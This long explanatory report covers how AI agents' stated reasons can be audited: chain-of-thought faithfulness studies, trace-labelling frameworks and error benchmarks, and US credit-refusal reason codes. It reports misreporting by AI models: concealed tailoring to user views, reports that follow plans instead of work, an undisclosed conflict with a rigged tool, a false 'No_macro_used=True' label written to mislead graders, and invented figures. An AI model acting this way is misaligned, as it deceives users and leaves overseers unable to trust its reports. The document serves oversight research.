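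Written reasoning is more informative when a model can't use the hint without some work. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compares simple hints, which give the answer outright, with complex ones, which require a calculation. Across eleven models, the written reasoning remained informative when the model had to do the calculation. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a model's reasoning and measures the effect on what follows. It finds that task difficulty affects how much the reasoning matters. So written reasons are probably most reliable when the model needs them to reach its answer.

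Agents raise a further problem because they get most of their facts from tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects how faithfully models explain their answers. They gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt also contained a sign of the user's own views, worded identically whether it appeared in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Among answers that matched the user's views, the researchers counted how often the model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to them.

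All 15 models disclosed this less often when the sign came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points depending on the model. They also disclosed it less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material, such as emails, than when they read a summary. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between the two channels by at most 7 points.

For oversight, the most useful figure is how often an answer follows the cue with no record of the decision to do so:

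undisclosed rate = rate of following the cue × (1 − rate of disclosure)

If half of all answers follow the cue and this is disclosed in the reasoning for 40% of them, the undisclosed rate is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. These numbers are illustrative, though the models did follow the cue about half the time. In the lamp refund, the agent received the order, the policy and the fraud flag through tools. This evidence suggests that the agent is less likely to mention their influence in its written reasons than that of something the customer wrote.

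This result has some limits. Another model judged the reasoning, and a second judge found more disclosure in every model, though the main pattern held. The researchers also wrote the tool calls instead of letting the models choose them. A user's political views are also quite different from a fraud flag, which a model has little reason to be discreet about.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) studied agents that chose their own actions in simulated poker games. In one version, each agent had to write four labelled lines before acting: its estimated chance of winning, the price of staying in as a share of the pot, the rule it was applying, and its decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the price, raise if it was more than 0.05 above the price, and call otherwise.

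The agents nearly always did what they had announced. Decisions stated on a labelled line contradicted the action in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But the decision often didn't follow from the stated reasons. In one hand, an agent put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the price at 0.167, and correctly restated the rule, which required a raise. It then called, explaining that its hand was only marginal.

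Claude Haiku 4.5 made this kind of error in 218 of 1,928 decisions (11%), and in all but one it chose a more cautious action than its rule required. DeepSeek-Reasoner made the error in only 3% of decisions. In a separate run, an instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut Haiku's rate from 13.9% to 6.8%. The test doesn't depend on anyone's view of good poker, because it compares an agent's decision with the agent's own stated numbers and rule. However, it can't detect stated reasons that fit the decision but had nothing to do with it. *Project Ariadne* (2026) looked for such cases by experiment and found, in thirty audits of agents' reasoning, that the written steps often did not drive the final decision.

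Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used programming agents for ordinary work, with 355,942 tool calls in total. They compared the agent's final report with the log and with the plan the agent had stated earlier. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A summary has to leave things out, but reports on sessions that later needed human correction were no more complete than the others.

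To test whether the reports described the plan instead of the work, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then measured how much of the report's sequence appeared in the same order in the plan and in the log. Reports generally resembled the plan no more than they resembled the work, but they became more like the plan as the work departed from it. Reports may therefore be least reliable when something unexpected has happened, which is when a manager is most likely to read one.

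They also used a language model to judge whether the log supported each of the agent's claims, then judged 99 of the claims by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims they found unsupported, so they drew no conclusions about how often agents make false claims. A company that plans to have a second model check an agent's reasons should first test that model against human judgments in the same way.

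### When the agent picks its reason from a list

None of these experiments had an agent choose its reason from a fixed list, so nobody knows how often such a choice would be wrong, though the results suggest what to expect.

A list makes checking easier because software can read a labelled choice without having to interpret prose. Wang also tried to extract the poker agents' decisions from their prose, and the apparent rate of contradiction rose to 22–26%, mostly because the software misread sentences that mentioned several options.

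But a fixed list of codes can also hide the kind of error that Wang found. That error was visible only because the agent, which had a 0.42 chance of winning, had written down both its numbers and the rule it broke. A single code such as CALLED_ON_GOOD_ODDS would have looked correct. An agent that selects a code should therefore also record the facts it relied on, including any that counted against its choice.

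The list also limits what the agent can disclose. An agent writing in prose might mention that it gave a customer the benefit of the doubt because the customer sounded so upset. If the list has no code for this reason, the agent can't report it. Adding the code makes disclosure possible but doesn't make it likely, especially if another code is also true and sounds more acceptable.

The results on calculation are discouraging here too, because written reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to do the task. Choosing a code after deciding on a refund takes almost no work and contributes nothing to the decision. Asking for the code first might help, because the model could then use it when deciding, but it could still choose a code to fit a decision it was already going to make.

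These errors may not cancel out over thousands of refunds, even partly, as random errors might. The poker errors nearly all went in one direction and were far more common in one model than in another. If errors in reason codes follow the same pattern, a monthly count could be badly skewed, and it could change when the shop switches models even though customers and policy stay the same.

### An answer that the tool did not give

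Anthropic found a clear case of an agent's account differing from its record while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that runs code. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model's instructions required it to report results accurately and stated that the user could not see the tool's output. The model called the tool, received 492, and answered 491 without mentioning the conflict.

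The answer was right, but a user would assume that it came from the tool. Vispute and Kadam's reconciler would not have flagged a problem, because the agent did call the tool it reported, with the inputs it reported. The program that copies tool responses would have stored the 492, but the reconciler's listed checks don't include comparing results. A reason code such as CALCULATED_WITH_TOOL would have been equally misleading, because the tool ran but the answer did not come from it.

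A second case, from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, involves an actual label. The instructions for a task prohibited macros, which are stored sets of commands, but the model used one and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Software that collected such labels would have counted this as compliance, although anyone who read the script could have seen the macro. Both cases come from testing or training, so neither shows how often this happens with real customers.

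### Reading the model's internal activity

In both cases the researchers could examine more than the text. A language model processes words as long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe these numbers in words and another copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The training rewards the two copies for closer reconstructions, because a closer reconstruction means the description captured more of what was in the numbers.

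For the arithmetic problem, the descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own answer. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. In the macro case, the descriptions referred to someone grading the task and to the false label as a way to mislead them. None of this appeared in the model's written output.

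These methods can therefore produce evidence about causes that a trace doesn't contain, but the descriptions are generated text and can be wrong. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, warns that the descriptions sometimes invent details of the conversation, and advises looking for recurring themes and confirming them by other means. In one exercise, an automated auditor had to find a motive that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions and in under 3% without them. The method also generates hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation it reads, so it would be too expensive for a shop to run on every step of every refund. A shop that rents its model usually has no access to the activations.

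The need for such methods is growing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakens the reassuring result about calculations, because newer models may not need to write out their reasoning on problems where older models did.

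Lindsey's team at Anthropic has therefore moved towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved. Its tools for turning a model's internal activity into text already contribute to the monitors Anthropic runs on models in use, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. They are more useful for investigating a single incident after someone notices that the agent's account does not match the log.

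## Labels worked out afterwards from the trace: the Sapienza framework

A company that doesn't want to rely on an agent's own account of its reasons can have separate software label the trace after the run. Vineis and colleagues at Sapienza University of Rome propose a method that needs only the agent's trace, so it works with agents of many designs. The method produces a structured report, with labels for each part of the task at each step, and a short prose explanation for people who won't read the report.

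### From a goal to three yes-or-no values

The framework first splits the user's goal into requirements, each small enough to check separately. A question about the release dates of two films would become one requirement per film. A requirement can be a fact that the answer must contain or a constraint, such as a format. The software can write the whole list at the start, as it did in the experiments, or add to it during the run.

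For each requirement at each step, the framework records three values:

- Behaviour: does the agent's next action treat the requirement as met?
- Internal evidence: does anything the agent wrote, such as a reflection or the text it sent to a tool, support it?
- External evidence: does anything from outside the agent, such as a tool's output, support it?

An agent that finds the first film's date and moves on to the second film has acted as if the first requirement were met, while one that searches for the first date again has not. Inferring the agent's position this way is sensible but can misjudge a careful agent. If an agent finds a date and then looks for a second source, it is still treating the requirement as open, so the framework would probably record that it missed the evidence it already had.

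### The eight labels

Three yes-or-no values give 2³ = 8 combinations, and each has a fixed label:

label = f(behaviour, internal evidence, external evidence)

| Acted as if met | Own statements support it | Outside results support it | Label | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully Grounded | The agent moved on, with support from its own words and from outside. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self Grounded | The agent moved on, with only its own words as support. |
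| Yes | No | Yes | Externally Grounded | The agent moved on, with support from outside. |
| No | No | No | Genuine Gap | The agent had no support and didn't act as if it had. |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded | The agent moved on with no support in the trace. |
| No | Yes | No | Missed Internal Evidence | The agent had written the answer but didn't act on it. |
| No | No | Yes | Missed External Evidence | A tool had returned the answer but the agent didn't act on it. |
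| No | Yes | Yes | Missed Recognition | Both kinds of support existed and the agent acted on neither. |

Vineis and colleagues class Fully Grounded, Self Grounded, Externally Grounded and Genuine Gap as matches between behaviour and evidence, and the rest as mismatches.

A match doesn't mean the answer is right. An agent that copies a wrong date from a website is labelled Externally Grounded, and one that happens to guess the right date is labelled Ungrounded. The labels don't cover motive either. If the agent states an intent, as Vispute and Kadam want, the statement counts only as something the agent wrote.

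### A run labelled by hand

Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, describe a real run that shows how the labels work. It comes from TRAIL, a public collection of traces that Vineis and colleagues also used. A user wanted the airflow figures for two items, Cheater and Cheater Beater, from tests on a YouTube channel. The main agent passed the search to a second agent, which got errors when it tried to scroll down a page and reported that it couldn't find the numbers. The main agent then answered "1325, 1250", approximate values supposedly based on what people in the community remembered, though no tool had returned either figure.

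For the requirement "give the airflow figure for Cheater", all three values are "no" during the search, so the label is Genuine Gap. When the agent answers, behaviour becomes "yes" and external evidence stays at "no". The value for internal evidence is debatable. If the agent's sentence about approximate values counts as support, the label is Self Grounded. If the requirement is for the figure from the tests themselves, an approximation doesn't support it and the label is Ungrounded.

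This choice matters because the framework counts Self Grounded as a match, so a made-up number could pass as acceptable. For facts that an agent can only learn from outside, such as a customer's balance, an auditor should treat Self Grounded as a warning. Madvil and colleagues' own software also commented inconsistently on this run. One comment described the answer as "fabricated", while another said the agent "responsibly provided approximate values".

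The lamp refund shows a different problem. The customer asked for $180 back and didn't mention fraud checks, so a list of requirements drawn from that message would probably not mention the flag, and neither would the labels. The shop could add a requirement that the account have no active flag. The label would then be Ungrounded, because the agent paid without writing anything about the flag and the tool's output contradicted the requirement. But an agent that had never opened the account would get the same label, because "no" covers both missing evidence and contrary evidence.

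### Which steps use a language model

Once the three values are in place, ordinary software assigns the label. Most of the judgement comes earlier.

| Step | What does it | Where error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Put the log into a standard form | Conversion software | The log may lack an event. |
| Split the goal into requirements | Apparently a language model | It may omit a requirement or merge two. |
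| Propose the three values, with pointers to the trace | Language model | It may misread a step or cite the wrong one. |
| Check the pointers | Fixed rules, plus an optional check of meaning | A valid pointer may lead to text that doesn't support the value. |
| Assign the label | Fixed rules | None of its own, but a wrong value gives a wrong label. |
| Write the prose explanation | Language model, using only the report | It may leave out or distort something in the report. |

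The fixed rules always give the same label for the same three values. This is a weaker guarantee than a policy gate's, because a gate compares numbers such as $180 and $200, while this framework's rules use values that a model inferred from a text.

### Pointers from the label to the trace

Vineis and colleagues require every "yes" to point to a place in the trace:

value = yes ⟹ at least one supporting reference

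A "yes" for behaviour must cite the agent's next action or the goal itself. A "yes" for evidence must cite something the agent wrote or received, depending on the kind of evidence. The software discards references to events that don't exist and won't accept the agent's own words as external evidence. If no valid reference remains, the value stays at "no".

A manager can therefore check a positive finding without reading the whole log. If the report on the lamp refund gives external evidence for "the amount is within the limit", the pointer leads to event 3, where the agent read the policy. But a valid pointer can still be misleading. For example, the model could wrongly mark the account as being in good standing and cite event 4, a real tool output that contains the fraud flag. Only the optional check of whether the cited text implies the requirement would catch this error.

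Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) tested a check of this kind in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*. Their system, SAURON, decides whether an agent met each item on a list of criteria. One model gathers evidence and makes claims about it. A separate model call is then given only a claim and the passage it cites, and rejects the claim if the passage doesn't support it. SAURON's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed failures and false alarms, was 0.96 with this check and 0.93 without it. The improvement was modest, and the system cost about a third less without the check.

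Ungrounded is the hardest label to verify because a "no" answer doesn't have to cite an event, so a reader has to search the whole trace to confirm that it contains no support. The label can also result from a citation error. If the model finds good evidence but cites the wrong event, the software discards the reference, and a step that deserved Externally Grounded becomes Ungrounded. An auditor may prefer errors in this direction, but a manager who counts Ungrounded steps could overestimate how often the agent guesses.

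### How accurate the reports are

Vineis and colleagues tested the framework on 548 traces of agents answering questions from GAIA, a set of research tasks that require tools, and HotpotQA, where an answer combines facts from several documents. They built a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and a second agent that plans, acts and reflects in a loop. Each agent answered 116 GAIA questions and 100 HotpotQA questions. The researchers also included TRAIL's existing traces for the same 116 GAIA questions.

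The evaluation compared the Sapienza framework with two simpler methods that used the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In one, the model filled in the whole structured report from a single prompt. In the other, it explained the raw trace directly in prose. Each method had up to 20 attempts per trace. The framework always produced its report and explanation, but the single-prompt report failed on 14 traces and the direct explanation on 99.

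To measure accuracy, a person built a reference report by hand for each of 32 traces, which came from 12 questions. The score is the share of this reference that the software reproduced:

score = entries that match in every detail ÷ all entries in the person's report

Each entry covers one requirement at one step, and the whole entry counts as an error if its value, label or pointer is wrong. The framework averaged 0.82 and the single prompt 0.06. The framework did best on the ReAct agent (0.90), followed by the planning agent (0.84) and TRAIL's agent (0.64).

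The gap between 0.82 and 0.06 is partly due to a weak baseline, since a small model had to fill in a long form all at once under strict marking. The 0.82 score is more useful than the gap to a company considering the framework. In a ten-step run with three requirements, it would mean errors in five or six of the 30 entries. The score doesn't penalize requirements that the software invents. Only one person built each reference, so nobody knows how closely a second person would have matched it.

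People also rated 89 of the prose explanations. They gave a positive overall rating to 97% of the framework's explanations and 31% of the direct ones. Raters found 73% of the direct explanations reasonably complete but judged 46% unfaithful to the trace, so these explanations often looked better than they were. When the framework's narrator worked from the single-prompt report, 55% of its explanations got a positive rating, so much of the framework's advantage comes from its report rather than its writing.

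Vineis and colleagues don't report the total number of raters or how well they agreed. The ratings measure the quality of the explanations, not whether they would help a lay reader make better decisions. All the tasks were questions with definite answers, and none required an agent to weigh, for example, a refund policy against a customer's history.

### Cohen's kappa

The missing second annotator matters because people often disagree about how to classify the same events. Researchers usually measure agreement between two raters with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

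κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each label 50 of the same 100 refunds "damaged" and the other 50 "late", and they agree on 80. If they had assigned the labels at random, they would have agreed on about 50. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, meaning they achieved 60% of the possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

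Correcting for chance agreement makes a big difference when a label is rare. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people decided separately whether each of 17 error codes applied to an agent's run. They agreed on 86.8% of decisions, but kappa was only 0.47. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 75% of decisions by chance, since most codes don't apply to most runs and both people usually answered "no". A language model agreed with the two people about as well as they agreed with each other, with 88.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.54.

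Kappa can also be misleadingly low when nearly everything gets the same rating. On one measure of faithfulness, Vineis and colleagues' judge model agreed with human raters on 97% of the framework's explanations, yet kappa was slightly below zero. The people had rated all of these explanations as at least partly faithful, so the ratings barely varied. It therefore helps to check how many bad explanations the judge flagged. Across all three methods, it flagged only 11 of the 33 that people rated poorly overall. When it had the framework's report to compare with, it flagged 14 of the 16 that people found unfaithful to the trace.

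### TRAIL and the difficulty of finding errors

Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, had four people with software debugging experience mark errors in 148 agent traces. They found 841 errors and gave each one a category and a location. Annotating a trace took 30 to 40 minutes, or nearly two hours with checks. Reviewers went over 63 of the traces and changed 5% to 6% of the steps. Deshpande and colleagues take this as a sign of high agreement, but two independent sets of labels would be stronger evidence, because a reviewer who sees an existing label may accept it even if they would have chosen a different one.

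Madvil and colleagues found inconsistencies in TRAIL's labels. In one trace, the agent kept calling a scrolling tool with invalid inputs. The annotators blamed the tool call in steps 4 and 5 but the model in steps 6 and 7, although the mistake was the same. Two categories, Goal Deviation and Instruction Non-compliance, have nearly identical definitions, and one step received both labels for the same behaviour. Some answers marked as model errors on TRAIL may therefore be reasonable alternative readings.

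Even so, the scores are low. In 2025, the best model identified both the location and the category correctly for 18% of errors in research tasks and 5% in programming tasks. Sanayei and colleagues repeated the test in October 2026 with a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which got 22% and 4% when it read each trace in one pass. SAURON, using the same model to examine small portions of the trace, got 44% and 10%. The SAURON run cost $841, or nearly $6 a trace, so a shop would probably use such a system on only a sample of refunds.

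Madvil and colleagues' system also examines steps separately, and it scored 62% and 64% with the older GPT-5.4. These figures aren't comparable with SAURON's because Sanayei and colleagues measure the share of known errors that a system finds, whereas Madvil and colleagues measure the share of a system's reports that are correct. A system that reports only a few obvious errors could score well on the second measure while missing most of the problems. Both teams still found large gains from reading a trace in pieces, which supports Vineis and colleagues' step-by-step design.

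### MAST and other fixed lists

TRAIL tests whether a system can find errors. Other researchers start with runs they know failed and assign each one a failure type from a list. They often use MAST, which lists 14 failure types for systems in which several agents work together. The types fall into three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results.

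According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a language model's labels had 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77 when compared with experts' labels in the original tests of MAST. *Ask Your Advisor* used a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to label more than 1,600 failed runs, and reports 87.5% exact agreement on the main failure type. That percentage isn't corrected for chance, so it can't be compared with the kappa of 0.77.

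A list that works for one kind of agent may not suit another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that each keep their own private records. Three of MAST's failure types, including the loss of conversation history, don't arise there because they depend on a shared process. Several failures that do occur in those systems have no equivalent in MAST. A company that borrows a published list would therefore need to test it on its own agent's traces.

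Agreement on other lists varies widely. In *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026), two AI models labelling the same traces reached a kappa of 0.82. In *BenchTrace* (2026), two models reached between 0.23 and 0.64 on six tasks, with some of the lowest values where the list of failure types was more complex. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that models sometimes recognized broad categories but did poorly on detailed ones. These results favour short lists, at least when a model assigns the codes. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because both models may misread a trace in the same way.

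People also find it hard to locate the cause of a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators examined failed runs separately before discussing them. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa), was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step was decisive. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that experts often named different steps, and that repeated runs of the same model disagreed in much the same way. Some failures may have several causes, in which case a single label will always be partly arbitrary.

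### When several labels fit

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) shows how much the order of tests can distort a count of failure types. The study used written solutions to maths problems instead of agent traces, but labelled them the same way, with a model reading each failed attempt and assigning a failure type. In half of the 1,546 failures, the model found evidence for more than one type, and the software kept whichever of these it tested for first. Swapping the order of two tests changed the most common failure type for 11 of the 12 AI systems in the study. Across all possible orders, one type's share of failures ranged from 26% to 76%.

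The Sapienza labels avoid this problem for one requirement at one step, because exactly one of the eight combinations can apply. The problem returns if a company wants one code for a whole run. Three requirements over ten steps produce 30 labels, and someone has to decide which one appears on the dashboard.

Beesetty also had native speakers of eleven languages review 179 of the solutions. They almost always agreed with the model about whether an answer was correct (κ = 0.93). On whether the failure was of one particular type, they agreed with the model 50.7% of the time, when chance alone would give 45.7% (κ = 0.09). A second group of native speakers agreed with the first much more often (κ = 0.66), so people could apply the category fairly consistently. The model disagreed with them mainly because its instructions had a broader definition and no matching example. When Beesetty gave the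 same model the exact instructions the people had used, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64.

Sanayei and colleagues found something similar when they examined all 65 cases, out of 2,586 decisions, in which SAURON disagreed with human labels. In all but three, they disagreed about how to read the criterion, not what the trace contained. In 34 cases, SAURON had failed the agent over the literal wording or a single clause, while the human annotators considered the criterion satisfied overall. Clearer definitions and shared examples would probably remove disagreements of this kind, but more capable models may not.

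## Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give refused applicants specific reasons. A typical letter contains a few short phrases, such as "length of employment" or "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Many lenders use a calculation based on the applicant's credit score to choose these phrases, so credit refusals are a good place to see what happens when ordinary readers have to act on codes derived from a score.

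### How the duty arose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is a federal law against discrimination in lending. Congress amended it in 1976 to make lenders explain refusals, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. Before the amendment, a lender could simply tell applicants that they didn't meet its standards. One aim of the change was to educate applicants. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes the legislative history, in which applicants were expected to learn that the problem was, for example, a short time at their address, a recent change of job or too much debt. The other aim was to deter discrimination, on the theory that lenders who have to explain themselves are less likely to discriminate (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

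A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it can give its reasons in that notice or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator in this area, publishes sample letters in *Appendix C to Part 1002*. One of them has a checklist of 23 reasons, followed by a catch-all, "Other, specify".

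The lender must disclose its "principal reasons", meaning the main factors behind the refusal. Barocas and colleagues point out that neither the Act nor the regulation defines the term precisely. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, is stricter about where the reasons come from:

- If a scoring system refused the applicant, the reasons must be factors that the system scored.
- If an employee made the decision, the reasons must be factors that the employee actually reviewed.
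- If the lender uses both, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. If the score fell in a grey area and an employee then refused the loan, they must come from both stages.
- If one fact, such as a bankruptcy, led to an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

A lender that had enough information to decide can't give "incomplete application" as its reason, which closes off an easy excuse.

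An AI agent that read applications and decided them itself would fit these rules badly. It would have no score to divide among factors, and the commentary's rule for human judgement refers to what "the person making the decision" reviewed. Neither the agent's execution trace nor its own explanation would reliably show which facts affected its decision.

### Four reasons and FICO's numbered codes

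Regulation B doesn't limit the number of reasons, but according to its commentary, more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a separate law on the use of credit reports, sets a firmer limit. A lender that relied on a credit score to refuse someone must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. Barocas and colleagues observe that lenders in practice keep to four under both laws. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* notes that the Fair Credit Reporting Act also applies to some decisions about jobs and insurance.

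Four is a sensible number of reasons to give in a letter, but the commentary also forbids a lender to leave out any principal reason. A lender with six factors of nearly equal weight has to give all six or decide that two weren't principal. Nobody has defined "principal" closely, so the lender has a lot of discretion.

FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit scores, supplies each score with a few numeric codes for the key factors, the ones that lowered it most. In widely used versions of the score, code 39 stands for a serious delinquency (a payment that is very late), 10 for balances too high in proportion to credit limits, 14 for the length of time the accounts have existed, and 08 for too many recent inquiries. The lender's software turns each code into a sentence. This is cheap and consistent, and an applicant can look the code up.

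But FICO's codes explain the score, which may not be why the lender refused credit. Suppose someone with a good score applies for a large loan on a small income. The score still comes with codes, perhaps 14 and 08, for whatever kept it below the maximum. The lender refuses because of the income, which isn't in the credit file. Under the commentary, disclosing the key factors behind a score therefore doesn't satisfy the duty to give specific reasons for a refusal. The CFPB's sample letters have separate spaces for the score factors and the reasons for refusal, and a reader who doesn't know why there are two lists could easily act on the wrong one.

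### One scorecard, two leading reasons

A scorecard, the simplest kind of scoring system, awards points for each factor and adds them up. The invented example below has four factors. "Credit use" is the share of available credit that an applicant is using. The near-passing column gives the average points for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark.

| Factor | Maximum | Applicant | Near-passing average | Applicant's shortfall from maximum | Applicant's shortfall from near-passing average |
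|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 75 | 30 | 40 | **45** | 10 |
| Credit use | 60 | 25 | 50 | 35 | **25** |
| File age | 50 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| Inquiries | 40 | 30 | 35 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 225 | 105 | 150 | 120 | 45 |

Payment history is the leading reason when the applicant's points are compared with the maximum (45 points lost), but credit use is the leading reason when they are compared with those of applicants who only just pass (a shortfall of 25). The arithmetic is right in both columns. The leading reasons differ because applicants who only just pass have also lost many points on payment history, but do much better than this applicant on credit use.

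The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick reasons from a score. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants who scored near the passing mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to either of these. Measuring from the maximum is not one of the two methods, but it can lead to the same reason. If all applicants averaged 60 points for payment history and 45 for credit use, this applicant would be 30 and 20 points below them, and payment history would again be the main reason. A lender could therefore give either factor as the main reason and point to an approved method.

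If a scorecard has only four factors and the lender lists them all, the choice of method affects only their order. With a dozen factors, it could also affect which four the lender reports to the applicant. Barocas and colleagues add that it isn't clear whether firms use the two official methods.

### Shapley attribution

The table works because the score is a sum of points. Many newer credit models don't add points this way. In a gradient-boosted model, for example, which combines many small decision trees, the effect of high credit use can depend on whether the applicant has also paid late, so there is no column of points to subtract.

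Lenders can use an attribution instead, which divides the model's score among its inputs. Shanklin and colleagues examine a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for refusal letters, called baseline Shapley. It has three steps:

1. Choose a reference, such as the record of an approved applicant.
2. Start from the reference and switch its factors, one at a time, to the refused applicant's values. Note how much the score changes at each switch.
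3. Repeat this for every possible order of switching, and average the changes for each factor.

In symbols, for factor j:

contribution of j = average over all orders of (score after switching j − score before switching j)

The contributions always add up to the whole difference between the two records:

sum of contributions = applicant's score − reference's score

On an ordinary scorecard, the order makes no difference, because switching credit use lowers the score by the same number of points whenever it happens. The method therefore gives the same shortfalls as subtraction. With the near-passing averages as the reference, it would return 10, 25, 5 and 5.

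The order matters when factors interact. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high credit use together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the record. (The units are log-odds, a common scale for risk. A rise in the chance of default from 10% to 20% is about 0.81 on this scale.) If credit history switches before credit use, it adds nothing and credit use adds 4. If credit use switches first, the amounts are reversed. Each therefore gets 2 on average:

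2 + 2 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5

A letter with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But fixing either the short history or the high credit use would remove 4 points of risk, more than fixing either factor in the letter. If the credit-use figure were a clerical error, nothing in the letter would prompt the applicant to check it.

### The same applicant against two groups

Shapley attribution also needs a reference, so it has the same problem as the scorecard. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much the choice of reference matters. They simulated credit files, so they knew every applicant's true risk, and trained a gradient-boosted model on them. They ran the simulation five times with 300,000 records each. The model sorted the contents of each file into six groups of factors: revolving credit (mainly credit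 cards), late payments, file age, inquiries and new accounts, instalment loans, and public records. They set the cutoff to refuse the riskiest 20% of applicants.

In each run, Sudjianto and Burakov compared each of 400 refused applicants with 50 people who had narrowly passed. They picked the 50 in two ways, either at random from all the narrow passers or by taking those whose files the model treated as most similar to the applicant's.

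Changing only the comparison group changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants. The most common change, for 11% of applicants, was from late payments to revolving credit. Sudjianto and Burakov also kept the comparison group fixed and replaced the trained model with the true risk formula, which changed the leading reason for 7%. The choice of group therefore changed the leading reason more than four times as often as the model's errors did. A lender could make its model more accurate and still have this larger source of variation in its letters.

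One applicant in the simulation had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. These are the results against the two groups:

| | Random narrow passers | Similar narrow passers |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a payment 30 or more days late | 54% | 100% |
| Average share of credit limit in use | 53% | 27% |
| Contribution of late payments | **1.87** | 0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | **1.14** |
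| Contribution of file age | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total difference in risk score | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Against the random group, the applicant's credit use is exactly average, so it can't explain the refusal. The late payments explain more than the whole gap, because other parts of the file count slightly in the applicant's favour. Against the similar group, late payments explain much less, because everyone in it has paid late too, and credit use explains more. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was so large. The 32% comes from invented files with interactions built in, so real lenders could see more changes or fewer.

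The commentary's wording is closer to the random group, since it refers to the average of applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. A lender that preferred lookalikes would have to argue that the results were substantially similar, which seems hard when a third of the leading reasons change. However, lists of four reasons may overlap more than their first entries do.

File age counts against this applicant in the table's random comparison and would be the second reason in a letter, even though the applicant's oldest account is more than 24 years old. Sudjianto and Burakov had designed the simulation so that a young file lowers the risk of someone with high credit use, and an old file raises it. Regulation B doesn't require a lender to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, and the commentary accepts "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence".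 A letter could say only "length of credit history", and anyone with a 24-year-old account would think the lender had made a mistake.

Even a correct attribution may be too broad to print in a refusal letter. Sudjianto and Burakov treat balance, limit and credit use as one group, because changing one without the others would produce an impossible credit file. If the result is "revolving credit", someone still has to decide whether the code in the letter should be for a high balance, a low limit or the ratio between them.

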